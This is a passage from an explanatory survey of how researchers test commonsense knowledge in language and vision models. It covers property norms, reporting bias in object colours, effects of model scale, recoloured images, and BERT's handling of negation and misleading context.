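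Only "horns" is false. "Eyes" and "ears" are true but not distinctive. The Spearman correlation between the model's probabilities and people's production frequencies was 0.32 across all the "has" prompts and 0.11 for "is" prompts. These correlations show that RoBERTa-large doesn't rank properties as people do, but they don't measure how many of its answers were false.

For questions with several right answers, Weir and colleagues used mean average precision. For each right answer, the tester finds what share of the words ranked at or above it are right, then averages these shares, first within each question and then over all questions. If a question's three right answers come first, second and sixth, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the average is 0.83. On the "has" prompts, RoBERTa-large scored 0.32 over the full shared vocabulary. Dropping the words "Everyone knows that" lowered its score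 by nearly 0.3. People had been explicitly asked for properties, but without those three words the model had little to indicate that "has" should introduce a body part rather than a verb, as in "has arrived".

Visual Property Norms, the test by Hagström and Johansson with 614 allowed answers, uses only the visual properties from the CSLB norms. They averaged each model's results over eight templates, so no template had to be picked with the answers in hand. They also scored the models with five versions of the key, each requiring a property to have a higher production frequency:

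| Minimum number of people, out of 30 | Entries in the key |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6,541 |
| 5 | 3,641 |
| 10 | 2,001 |
| 20 | 613 |
| 30 | 27 |

Very few visual properties come to everyone's mind. The cut-off also makes some true answers count as wrong. Nine people wrote that a plum has flesh, so "flesh" is correct if the minimum is five people and wrong if it is ten.

All eight models, which date from 2022 or earlier, scored higher as the minimum rose. Hagström and Johansson take this to mean that models' answers match people's better on more apparent properties. That is plausible, but raising the minimum changes the questions as well as the answer key. A concept drops out once none of its properties reaches the minimum, so the strictest versions contain only concepts with a very obvious property. Models trained on images as well as text had no clear advantage over models trained on text such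 as image captions.

Apidianaki and Garí Soler studied adjectives that describe properties a noun already implies. For example, "red" adds almost nothing to "strawberry", though it helps identify which cars are meant in "red car". They took 509 nouns from the older norms, with about three adjectives each, and tried eleven templates. With the best template for BERT-large, "most [noun, plural] are [MASK]", the model ranked a listed adjective in its top ten predictions for 56.4% of nouns. This measure is generous, and they chose the best template using the same nouns.

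The answer key was strict. It listed only "knitted" and "colourful" as adjectives for mittens, so BERT's "thick", "white" and "red" got no credit. For a bomb, "lethal" counted as correct but "deadly" did not. Accepting synonyms from WordNet raised the scores.

They then asked two linguistics postgraduates to judge BERT-large's top ten answers for 90 nouns, whether or not the norms listed them. Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond chance:

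κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two judges had an agreement score of 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at the level of chance. Much of the difficulty is in deciding whether a word such as "empty" describes balloons in general or just the state of some balloons.

### Asking people to judge

Ratings can cover properties that people don't think to mention, such as the turtle's head. The colour tests rely on judgements of this kind. But people also disagree when they judge statements. Apidianaki and Garí Soler used labels that Herbelot and Vecchi had collected in 2015 from three native speakers, who chose "all", "most", "some", "few" or "no" for each property. For how many balloons are round, the three chose "most", "some" and "no". Suresh and colleagues had at least five people judge each of 10,545 pairs of object and property,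 and the judges disagreed on about 40% of the pairs.

Apidianaki and Garí Soler tried to use the three speakers' labels as an answer key by masking the first word of sentences such as "[MASK] bananas are healthy". Where the property holds for nearly every member of the class, BERT-base ranked "all" above "some" in 56% of cases, counting only prompts with both words in its top ten. Where "some" was the better answer, it ranked "all" higher about two-thirds of the time. These results are poor evidence about BERT's knowledge of bananas, because the sentence doesn't require a quantity word, and the most common first answer was "the".

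Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, argue that common sense has no single correct key and that testers should measure agreement instead. They used ratings of 4,407 statements, 581 of them from ConceptNet, by 2,046 people in the United States. About 23 people rated each statement, answering whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most others would. If *d* is the share who agree and *a* is the share who correctly predict the majority view, then

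consensus = 2 × |d − 0.5|

commonsensicality = √(consensus × a)

Of 22 people, 19 agreed with the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 expected others to agree. Its consensus is 0.73 and its commonsensicality is 0.83. When Nguyen and colleagues split the raters into random halves, the two halves' scores for the statements correlated at only 0.60.

This is a good argument against treating one tester's opinion as the truth, but it applies less to facts like birds having feathers than to many of the study's statements. These include aphorisms and lines from political campaign emails, which invite disagreement. Statements of fact scored 9.4 points higher on average than opinions. An answer key based on agreement also penalises a model for being right when most people are wrong.

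Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 models, from small Flan-T5 versions to GPT-5, the same yes-or-no questions and scored each model by how often it matched and predicted the majority view. Twenty-five scored below the median person. Larger models did better within most model families, but the top model was Mixtral-8x22B, which scored higher than 64.5% of people, and the much older Flan-T5-XXL scored about the same as a version of GPT-4. Almost all the models did better when the test contained only facts or only statements about the physical world.

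Recent models also matched people less closely when they listed properties than when they rated them. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated two property-listing studies with 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They sorted the listed properties into categories, such as sensory, emotional and social, and compared each word's mix of categories with people's. In the larger study, of 293 abstract nouns, the best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. When the models instead rated how strongly 751 nouns relate to dimensions such as colour and emotion, the best reached 0.76, against 0.89 for people. The two experiments used different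 words, so not all of the difference comes from the task. The listing result also concerns the kinds of property that models mention for abstract words such as "justice", and it may not hold for concrete words such as "turtle" and "plum".

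## Object colours and what writers leave unsaid

Typical colour is convenient for comparing people, text and models. Most people can say what colour carrots are, a program can count how often writers put each colour word before "carrot", and a model can rank the same colour words. If the model ranks the wrong colour first, a tester can check whether that colour is also the most frequent in the text.

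Paik and colleagues found that "green banana" appears 332% more often than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, even though most bananas people eat are yellow. Writers seldom need to mention that a banana is yellow.

### Reporting bias

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) introduced the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how common something is in the world and how often people write about it. Gordon and Van Durme were concerned about programs that collect general knowledge from text and place more trust in statements that appear more often. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million times. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but the same web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

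Part of their explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that people give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A writer may mention "a blue pencil" but has little reason to write "a yellow pencil", because most readers would already assume the pencil is yellow. People also prefer to write about things that interest them, such as murders.

Despite the bias, the typical colour is sometimes still mentioned more often. "Brown hair" appears 594,997 times in this text and "red hair" 382,989 times, although mentions of red hair are far out of proportion to how common it is. A program that only counts words will therefore get some typical colours right.

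Text also contains indirect evidence about what is normal. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Van Durme point out that even the phrase "the blue pencil" is evidence that pencils are not always blue. A program that counts word pairs would treat the phrase as evidence that pencils are blue, but a better learner could use it as a hint that they usually aren't.

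Shwartz and Choi tested whether language models are such learners. They used US statistics to estimate how often events from blinking to being murdered happen to a person. They then compared these frequencies with word counts and with the scores models gave words after phrases such as "The person is". The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimated frequencies, where lower is closer, was 2.94 for the word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models did better than the word counts on some everyday actions, such as eating, but overestimated the frequency of rare events, such as dying, even more than the counts did.

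This test is a little unfair to the models. "The person is breathing" is true of nearly everyone, but people seldom write it, and the prompt isn't a question about how often things happen. A model can therefore give "breathing" a low probability and still have learned that people breathe.

The colour test by Shwartz and Choi can reward a model for copying reporting bias. They took Wikipedia sentences in which a colour describes a noun, masked the colour and counted the original word as correct. BERT-large scored 56.4%, and 70.1% after further training on more than a million of these sentences. But the most common colour for a banana in those sentences is green, and after the training both BERT-large and RoBERTa-large ranked green first in "The ___ banana is tasty". Shwartz and Choi note that the answer key still favours unusual colours and contains oddities such as "blue cat".

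### People, text and models on the same objects

Paik and colleagues got the answer key for CoDa's 521 objects by asking people. To choose the objects, they began with the labels from a large image collection and dropped those that occurred fewer than 25 times in Wikipedia. They also removed words for people, transparent things such as windows, and categories as broad as "food".

Crowd workers in the United States rated how often each object comes in each of eleven colours, on a scale from 1 to 5. Paik and colleagues scaled each worker's ratings for an object to add up to one, then averaged them across workers. Every batch of objects included spinach, and the researchers rejected a batch unless the worker's ratings made spinach more than half green. Unlike feature norms, these ratings let a single person record that apples are often red, sometimes green and occasionally yellow.

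Workers chose an average of 6.2 colours per object, so even clear cases are spread out: yellow makes up 73% of the colour distribution for a lemon. A clustering program then grouped the objects by how spread out their colours were, regardless of which colours they were. This separated objects with one typical colour, objects with several, and objects with no fixed set.

To measure the text, Paik and colleagues counted two- and three-word sequences in which a colour word comes before the object's name. The probability of colour c for object o is its share of these counts:

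P(c | o) = count(c, o) / Σ_k count(k, o)

where k runs over the eleven colours. The table compares these counts from Google's books with people's ratings and with the models' predictions. The correlations are the average of Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ.

| | One colour | Several colours | Any colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 198 | 208 | 115 |
| Examples | carrot, spinach | apple, street light | shirt, car |
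| Mentions with a colour word in front, % | 5.6 | 9.7 | 20.3 |
| Accuracy of text counts, % | 43.9 | 30.3 | 33.9 |
| Accuracy of RoBERTa-large, % | 42.9 | 33.2 | 36.5 |
| Models' correlation with people | 0.401 | 0.422 | 0.429 |
| Models' correlation with text counts | 0.630 | 0.631 | 0.634 |

The third row is the most direct evidence of reporting bias. Writers put a colour word in front of "shirt" or "car" about one time in five, but in front of "carrot" or "spinach" about one time in eighteen. The order is the same in Wikipedia, though the percentages are much lower.

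For 43.9% of one-colour objects, the colour writers mention most often is the typical one. RoBERTa-large did about as well, but its figure is inflated because it uses the best of ten templates for each object. The models appear to have learned colours largely by imitating text. On one-colour objects, their correlation with the text counts was 0.630, but their correlation with people's answers was only 0.401. The text counts had a correlation of 0.385 with people's answers, so the models matched people about as well as the text did.

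Some of the 0.630 correlation may come from how common the colour words are rather than from the objects. Words such as "white" and "black" are common in text, so they probably have high counts for many objects, and a model will tend to give them high probabilities in many sentences. Two rankings that both place common colour words near the top will agree even if neither contains information about the objects. A tester could check this by measuring how well the models' prompt-only distribution, with the object hidden, correlates with the same counts.

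Paik and colleagues also conclude that models struggle most with one-colour objects, because writers leave those colours out. The evidence is weak. The models' correlation with people was 0.401 for these objects and 0.429 for objects of any colour. Results vary so much from object to object that a gap of that size could easily be chance.

They further report that models amplify reporting bias: the models' predictions are further from people's judgements than the text counts are. This is true on average over the 14 models they tested, for objects with one colour or several, but not of the best model, RoBERTa-large. On one-colour objects, its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.478 with people's judgements, compared with 0.417 for the text counts. The average is low because it includes much weaker models, such as the smallest version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, which scored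 between 0.2 and 0.3.

### Pictures or captions

If text leaves out obvious colours, a model trained on pictures might still learn them. Paik and colleagues tested CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with their captions. CLIP cannot fill in a blank, so they trained a small classifier, called a representation probe, to predict an object's colours from CLIP's internal activations. They did the same for text-only models. When the probes were trained on 311 objects, their predictions for new objects had an average correlation with people's answers of 0.639 for CLIP, 0.549 for RoBERTa-base and 0.540 for GPT-2. With only 13 training objects, CLIP's lead over RoBERTa-base was much smaller (0.455 to 0.427).

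Unlike RoBERTa, CLIP was trained on pictures and their captions, and people who write captions describe what they see. "A yellow banana on a plate" is a natural caption, though "I ate a yellow banana" would be odd in a diary. CLIP's lead over RoBERTa could therefore come from the pictures, the captions or both.

Norlund, Hagström and Johansson (2021), in *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language*, designed an experiment to separate the two and built the Memory Colors test for it. Eleven people named each object's colour, and an object stayed in the test only if at least eight of them agreed. All eleven agreed on 60 of the 109 objects. The average person matched the majority answer 93.7% of the time, which is slightly inflated because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Always answering with the most common colour scores 22.9%.

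They trained BERT-base further on 4.7 million captions, either alone or with the matching pictures. In a second version, they first removed every caption that contained both a colour word and the name of a test object, about 6% of the total. All scores are averages over 13 templates.

| Accuracy on Memory Colors, % | All captions | Colour captions removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no further training | 25.2 | 25.2 |
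| Trained on captions only | 72.4 | 46.0 |
| Trained on captions and pictures | 74.4 | 54.1 |
| The same, with an "imagined" picture | 87.0 | 73.3 |
| The same, with a real picture | 87.6 | 78.5 |

Training on captions alone raised BERT-base's score from 25.2% to 72.4%. Including pictures as well added only 2 more points. Without the colour captions, pictures made a difference of 8 points, so the model did learn some colours from them. The kind of text BERT was originally trained on therefore explains much of its poor score before the extra training.

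The caption-only model still scored 46.0% without the colour captions, so removing them didn't remove all the information. Norlund and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned some colours from synonyms that the filter missed. BERT may also have had some of this knowledge already and needed practice on captions to express it, in which case 25.2% was too low an estimate of what it knew.

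The "imagined" picture is a list of numbers that CLIP produces from the question's text, in the same format it uses for real pictures. Using it raised the score sharply, to 73.3%. But Norlund and colleagues filtered only their own captions, not the separate collection of captioned pictures that CLIP had learned from, so some of the gain could come from colours that CLIP had picked up from captions such as "yellow banana".

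Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, took their correct answers from photographs. Their dataset, ViComTe, uses the descriptions that people attached to objects in Visual Genome, a large set of annotated photos. ViComTe covers the colours of 2,877 objects, as well as shape, material, size and which objects appear together.

The Visual Genome rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.643 with people's colour judgements in CoDa, compared with 0.334 for rankings taken from Wikipedia sentences. For one-colour objects, the top colour matched people's 80.2% of the time for Visual Genome and 35.5% for Wikipedia. So people who label photos do often write down the obvious colour. Each source also has its own errors. Penguins come out as blue in the Wikipedia rankings because Wikipedia has an article on a species called the blue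 penguin. Mice come out as black in the Visual Genome rankings because most of the mice in the photos are computer mice.

Zhang and colleagues then compared BERT with Oscar, a model built on BERT and trained on pictures and captions together. They also trained a new model, CaptionBERT, on Oscar's captions without the pictures. CaptionBERT's colours agreed with CoDa better than BERT's did, and Oscar's agreed better still. The results from Memory Colors also showed that captions help and that pictures help further. But all these models, including Oscar, agreed best with the colours from Wikipedia.

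### Larger models

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that making a model larger does not improve its visual common sense. But they compared only two sizes of each model, and BERT-large is about three times the size of BERT-base. Their colour results were also mixed. With untuned prompts, BERT-large scored 30.3% and BERT-base 11.7%, while the large version of Oscar did worse than the small one.

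After tuning, BERT-base scored 47.4% and BERT-large still scored 30.3%. BERT-large's colour figures are identical before and after tuning, although tuning substantially improved every other model's. The table may contain a copying error, so the scores after tuning are poor evidence about the effect of model size.

Liu and colleagues tested models across a much wider range of sizes, from 350 million to 540 billion parameters. They used CoDa with one fixed template, either alone or after worked examples pairing other objects with their typical colours. The table gives results for the 198 one-colour objects. GPT-3's parameter counts are outside estimates, because OpenAI had not published them. Both correlations are Spearman's.

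| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, five examples | Correlation with people, five examples | Correlation with text counts, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text counts | – | 43.9 | – | – | – |
| GPT-3 ada | 350M | 20.2 | 19.7 | 0.217 | 0.423 |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3B | 30.8 | 32.3 | 0.350 | 0.503 |
| GPT-3 curie | 6.7B | 39.9 | 53.5 | 0.473 | 0.559 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175B | 71.2 | 82.3 | 0.599 | 0.533 |
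| PaLM | 8B | 34.8 | 53.0 | 0.509 | 0.607 |
| PaLM | 62B | 44.4 | 73.2 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| PaLM | 540B | 53.0 | 80.8 | 0.631 | 0.570 |

With five examples, the largest models named the right colour almost twice as often as the text counts did. The examples alone don't explain this, because RoBERTa-large scored only 15.4% on the full set of objects with the same template and five examples, compared with 64.9% for PaLM-540B. The largest models learned most typical colours without pictures, even though it had looked reasonable a year earlier to conclude, as Paik and colleagues did, that text-only training inherently limits what a model can learn about colour.

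PaLM provides better evidence than GPT-3 that size caused the improvement. The largest GPT-3 in this experiment was trained on text up to June 2021, and the smaller versions on text up to October 2019, so newer or better data may partly explain GPT-3's jump from 53.5% to 82.3%. Developers usually train the different sizes of a model on the same data, and PaLM's score still rose from 53.0% to 80.8%.

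Accuracy depends on more than model size. The 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model with a different design, scored 44.3% on all 521 objects without being given examples. PaLM-62B, about twenty times larger, scored 34.2% under the same conditions.

Some of the remaining errors are debatable. Liu and colleagues randomly sampled ten objects that PaLM-540B got wrong when given five examples. The model answered "yellow" for mangoes, where CoDa has orange, "black" for scorpions, where CoDa has brown, and "white" for sinks, where CoDa has grey. They considered only one answer, "red" for picnic baskets, a clear mistake. PaLM-540B missed about 38 of the 198 objects, so if one in ten of those was a clear mistake, it got only about four clearly wrong. But with a sample of only ten, the true share could be more than 40%. Liu and colleagues also judged the errors themselves while arguing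 that the model does well.

### Where the colours could have come from

Liu and colleagues argue that the largest models overcome reporting bias. They reason that as models grow, they at first match the text counts more closely, but beyond a certain size this match levels off or falls while agreement with people keeps rising. The figures with five examples fit this description, with the largest GPT-3 and the largest PaLM both agreeing more with people than with the counts.

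Without examples, they don't. The paper's main table appears to list Kendall values in the column for GPT-3's Spearman correlation with people. The table below therefore uses the Spearman values for all 521 objects from a fuller table in the appendix, which lists both measures.

| No examples | Correlation with people | Correlation with text counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 0.203 | 0.488 |
| GPT-3 babbage | 0.278 | 0.580 |
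| GPT-3 curie | 0.410 | 0.635 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 0.528 | 0.650 |
| PaLM-8B | 0.347 | 0.615 |
| PaLM-62B | 0.335 | 0.644 |
| PaLM-540B | 0.440 | 0.663 |

For both models, the correlation with the text counts rose with every increase in size, and even the largest versions correlated more strongly with the counts than with people's answers. When the prompt included one example, the two correlations were nearly equal for the largest models. The point where the two correlations cross therefore depends on the prompt as well as on model size.

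GPT-3 davinci still named the right colour for 71.2% of one-colour objects without being given examples. The two results can both be true, because a model could rank yellow first for bananas, which is enough to pass a test of typical colour, and still rank the remaining colours roughly by their counts in text.

A larger question is whether the counts reflect the models' training text, since they cover only a colour word followed almost immediately by the object's name, as in "green banana". Writers have the most reason to mention an unusual colour in such phrases, because the adjective distinguishes one kind of banana from the others. "Bananas turn yellow as they ripen" gives the typical colour but adds nothing to the count for "yellow banana". Liu and colleagues accept that the typical colour may appear in longer passages, and that a larger model may simply be better at memorising them.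 They also suggest that models may have learned how "most" changes a sentence, since a writer who says "most bananas" is unlikely to continue with an unusual colour.

Another problem is that the counts come from Google's books and Wikipedia, not the text on which GPT-3 and PaLM were trained. Liu and colleagues doubt that the difference is large enough to explain accuracies of 80%. But the kind of text can matter a lot. BERT-base gained 47 points on Memory Colors when trained on captions, and a large crawl of the web is likely to include captions and product descriptions.

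"Overcoming reporting bias" could therefore mean two things. One is naming the right colour for objects whose adjacent word counts are misleading, which the larger models clearly do in many cases. The other is inferring colours that the training text never gives, as a reader could infer from "the banana was still green" that bananas change colour. The larger models may have done this too, but the CoDa results don't show that they did. To find out, a researcher would have to search the training text for statements of each object's colour, then test the model on objects that have none. Liu and colleagues propose a search of this kind for T5, whose training text is public.

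Direct copying of the answer key is less of a worry. CoDa came out in October 2021, after the cut-off for the largest GPT-3's training text. The dates of PaLM's training data are unknown, but PaLM did not do much better than GPT-3.

Eleven colour words also make for a coarse test. As Liu and colleagues note, a model could match every object with its colour and still fail to classify scarlet as a kind of red. *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024) examines in finer detail how strongly people associate particular colours with particular concepts. Its three experiments compare GPT-4's ratings with people's, including ratings for quite abstract concepts. The paper presents GPT-4 as a way to find out whether a learner could get such associations from patterns in text. But GPT-4 can also process images, so a close match with people would not prove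 that text is enough.

### What captions leave out

Captions supply many of the colours that other text omits, but they leave things out too. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) looked for four kinds of information that captions seldom include: where objects are relative to each other, what happened before or after, how many things there are, and what is absent. For example, someone captioning a photo of a cat and a dog has little reason to mention that there are no parrots.

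They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions of captioned pictures from the web, describe a spatial relation visible in the picture. The word "black" occurs in 3.2% of the captions.

Kamath and colleagues then tested OpenCLIP, an openly released version of CLIP, in 32 combinations of model size and training data. Larger models and more data did not help with spatial relations or with "before" and "after", and they helped only slightly with negation. Counting improved, but too slowly to reach human accuracy with any realistic amount of computing. When the models chose between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of", they scored between 26% and 31%, while guessing would score 25%.

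Kamath and colleagues deliberately left colour out, so this doesn't contradict the finding that size helps with colour. Black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, so a model can learn what black looks like from any black object and what a horse looks like from any horse. But "before a game" and "before an exam" don't look alike. Colour words also appear in captions far more often than spatial relations do. A larger model can make better use of information scattered through its training data, but that helps little if the data contain hardly any of it.

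The title's claim about scale applies to models trained on captions that people wrote without special instructions. Closed models did far better on some of the same tests. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% on spatial relations, and GPT-4o scored 95.0% on before and after. Their developers have not published the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of this performance came from captions written with special instructions.

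Such captions are easy to get, because even untrained writers can report what they usually leave unsaid if someone asks them to. Kamath and colleagues asked people to describe 100 photographs. With the ordinary instructions for COCO, a standard set of captioned photos, 2% of captions mentioned something absent and 2% mentioned an earlier or later event. When the instructions asked for these things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%.

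### "Usually" and "in this picture"

A model that accepts pictures can confuse an object's typical colour with its colour in the picture. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built a dataset called Visual CounterFact to test this. They took 575 photographs of objects with well-known colours and changed the colours with editing software, making strawberries blue, for example, while keeping the texture and shading realistic. For each picture, they asked about either the object shown ("What color is this strawberry?") or that kind of object in general ("What color are most strawberries?").

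The table gives accuracy in percent for three models of 7 billion parameters.

| Question | Picture | LLaVA-Next | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This strawberry | Normal colour | 82.1 | 85.2 | 86.8 |
| This strawberry | Changed colour | 81.7 | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| Most strawberries | Normal colour | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| Most strawberries | Changed colour | 37.9 | 47.5 | 43.3 |

All three models could report the colour they were shown. When the question was about strawberries in general, a blue strawberry in the picture cut their accuracy roughly in half. The last row is better evidence of knowledge than the third, because a correct answer there can't come from the picture. In the third row the pictured strawberry is red, so a model can answer "red" by describing the picture, without any knowledge of the typical colour.

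A wrong answer in the last row doesn't show that the knowledge is missing either. Golovanevsky and colleagues converted the network's intermediate states into words at each layer to follow how the answer developed. In LLaVA-Next, the typical colour often became more likely in the middle and later layers, before the colour in the picture overtook it near the end.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, repeated the test with 469 of the recoloured objects and five models, asking, for example, what colour a strawberry is "here" or "usually". When the picture matched the typical colour, or the question was about the picture, the models scored between 86% and 96%. When asked for the usual colour of a recoloured object, they scored between 17.7% and 55.7%. Larger models scored higher on this question. Qwen2.5-VL scored 17.7% with 3 billion parameters and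 55.7% with 7 billion, and PaliGemma scored 32.4% with 3 billion and 44.6% with 10 billion.

They then looked for the parts of the network that produce the usual colour. They concentrated on attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the input to another, and on pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly. Switching off between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads changed 68–96% of the "usually" answers from the typical colour to the colour in the picture, but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the picture itself. In these models, then, describing the picture is the default, and giving the typical colour depends on additional components that do not always override it.

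Models also make the opposite mistake. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, showed models black-and-white line drawings with varying shares of the object coloured in, and asked what colour the object in the image was. When the drawing had no colour, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B still named the object's usual colour 15–25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and the 173 people who took the same test never did.

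When a fifth of each object was coloured in its usual colour, all five models named that colour for most objects, while people answered "white" about 70% of the time. On plain shapes such as pentagons, which have no usual colour, the models' answers were close to people's, so the difference on objects comes from what the models had learned about them.

These results are consistent with each other if models rely more on a picture when it gives stronger evidence of an object's colour. Shown a bright blue strawberry, models often answer "blue" even when the question is about strawberries in general. An uncoloured drawing shows only white paper, and models sometimes answer with the object's usual colour. The experiments used different models and different kinds of picture, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

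Text-only colour probes can also confuse an object's typical colour with the colour a writer is likely to mention. The templates that Paik and colleagues wrote for CoDa include "Most bananas are [MASK]." and "This banana is [MASK]." The first is about the typical colour. The second is about one banana, as is "The ___ banana is tasty", from Shwartz and Choi, and a writer who mentions one banana's colour may well be looking at a green one. "Green" is a reasonable prediction for such sentences, even from a model that would answer "yellow" if the prompt were clearly about bananas in general.

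## Negation, distractors and context

A model might complete "Birds can [MASK]." with "fly" because it has stored a fact about birds, or only because "birds" and "fly" often occur together. One way to tell the difference is to edit the prompt. If the model uses the fact, its answer should change when the edit changes the meaning, as in "Birds cannot [MASK].", and stay the same when the edit only adds an irrelevant word.

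Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, applied both edits to LAMA. They created 42,867 negated sentences by inserting "not" or a similar word by hand. Separately, they put a wrong answer and a question mark in front of the original sentence. They called the wrong answer a misprime, after psychology experiments in which one stimulus influences the response to the next. The table gives some of BERT-large's top answers, with their approximate probabilities.

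| Prompt | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birds can ___ | fly (0.61) | sing (0.10) |
| Birds cannot ___ | fly (0.74) | sing (0.03) |
| Talk? Birds can ___ | talk (0.82) | fly (0.08) |
| Lexus is owned by ___ | Toyota (0.25) | Renault (0.14) |
| Lexus is not owned by ___ | Ferrari (0.37) | Fiat (0.25) |
| Microsoft? Lexus is owned by ___ | Microsoft (0.30) | Google (0.12) |

BERT-large gave "fly" a higher probability after "cannot" than after "can". But it handled negation well in a prompt about who does not own Lexus, correctly predicting Ferrari and Fiat.

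### The same answer after "not"

Kassner and Schütze compared BERT-large's predictions for each sentence and its negated version. They measured how closely the two rankings of words agreed (Spearman's correlation, multiplied by 100) and how often the top answer was the same.

| Source of the facts | Number of facts | Correlation | Same top answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 2,996 | 88.6 | 31.3 |
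| SQuAD | 305 | 86.5 | 41.9 |
| T-REx, many subjects per answer | 20,006 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| T-REx, one subject per answer | 937 | 47.2 | 22.7 |

The rankings for plain and negated ConceptNet sentences could have a correlation of 88.6 even if their top words differed, because each ranking covers thousands of words and most of them fit neither sentence. Kassner and Schütze therefore also compared pairs of plain sentences with different subjects and answers, such as "Einstein born in" and "Newton born in". For most kinds of fact, those rankings agreed less than the plain and negated ones did, so changing the subject affected BERT-large's predictions more than adding "not" did.

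BERT-large gave the same top answer to the original and negated versions of 31.3% of the ConceptNet sentences. Its answer changed for the rest, so it did not simply ignore "not", but this measure doesn't show whether the new answers were true.

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested whether BERT prefers a true word to a false one, using sentences from experiments on how people process language. After "A robin is a", BERT should prefer "bird" to "tree", and after "A robin is not a", it should prefer "tree". Both sizes of BERT preferred the true word in 100% of the plain sentences and 0% of the negated ones, though the test has only 18 sentence subjects, such as "robin".

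BERT did much better on negated sentences that people might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". On these, BERT-large gave the true word a higher probability than the false one every time, though the set was tiny. Ettinger suspects that statements like these are more common in the training text. BERT-large's top answers for "quitting isn't very" included "easy" and "difficult", which can't both be right.

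Kassner and Schütze suggest that models handle negation badly because negated sentences are rare in their training text. To test whether BERT could learn negation from balanced text, they trained a new BERT-base on invented sentences, half of them negated. The sentences described 200 subjects with 20 adjectives, which formed ten pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad". Subjects belonged to groups with shared properties. For 70% of the subjects, the training text included every plain and negated sentence. For each of the rest, it included only the plain or only the negated sentences, and the model had to infer the others, for example that a subject was not bad if the text described it as good.

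The model's accuracy was about 90% on sentences it had seen and 20% on new ones, whether plain or negated. More negated text alone was therefore not enough, at least in this small artificial language. Kassner and Schütze then fine-tuned the model with labelled examples to classify whole sentences as true or false, and it classified every new sentence correctly. So BERT's design can represent the difference that "not" makes. But fine-tuning replaced the fill-in-the-blank task with classification, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's predictions for a gap improved.

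### A misleading first word

Kassner and Schütze tested misprimes only on questions that BERT-large had originally answered correctly, so its precision started at 100%. The table shows how many points its precision fell with each kind of misprime. The examples in brackets come before "Munich is located in [MASK]."

| Text added before the question | ConceptNet | T-REx, one subject per answer |
|---|---|---|
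| Random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 52.1 | 12.7 |
| Right answer to another question about the relation ("Somalia?") | 59.6 | 20.6 |
| Wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked highly ("Prussia?") | 82.9 | 30.1 |
| The same wrong answer, then 20 neutral sentences | 70.6 | 28.1 |

On ConceptNet's commonsense questions, BERT-large's score fell by 82.9 points when the misprime was a well-chosen wrong word and by 52.1 points when it was a random word, so only about 31 points of the larger drop can be due to the particular word chosen. Kassner and Schütze conclude from the random-word results that a misprime as such does not confuse BERT. That conclusion is reasonable for T-REx but not for ConceptNet, where a random word turned more than half of the correct answers into wrong ones.

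ConceptNet questions may be more fragile because they often have several good answers, and a small disturbance can make a different one rank first. For example, "talk" is a defensible answer for birds, since parrots can imitate speech. The ConceptNet test also had only 146 questions.

Testing only questions that BERT-large has already answered correctly makes any disturbance look more harmful than it is, because the model's score can't rise. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, avoided this by using all the questions from three of LAMA's sources, leaving out ConceptNet. After each question, they added a Wikipedia passage about a different subject, with a plausible wrong answer in it. On T-REx, these passages made 3.7% of BERT-large's answers worse and 3.3% better.

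This mild result depended on how they joined the two texts. BERT is also trained to predict whether one stretch of text follows another, with a special token between them. When Petroni, Lewis and colleagues put this token between the passage and the question, BERT-large's average precision fell by only 0.5 points from 30.5. When they joined them without it, precision fell by 12.4 points. Given the separated texts, BERT classified only 10–14% of the misleading passages as belonging with the question, compared with at least 94% of relevant ones. RoBERTa, which was not trained on this task, was easier to mislead. "Talk? Birds can [MASK]." has no separator, so the format may cause some of the errors seen with misprimes.

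The same sensitivity to context is useful when the context is relevant. With a passage about the right subject, BERT-large's average rose to 63.6.

### When the apple is rotten

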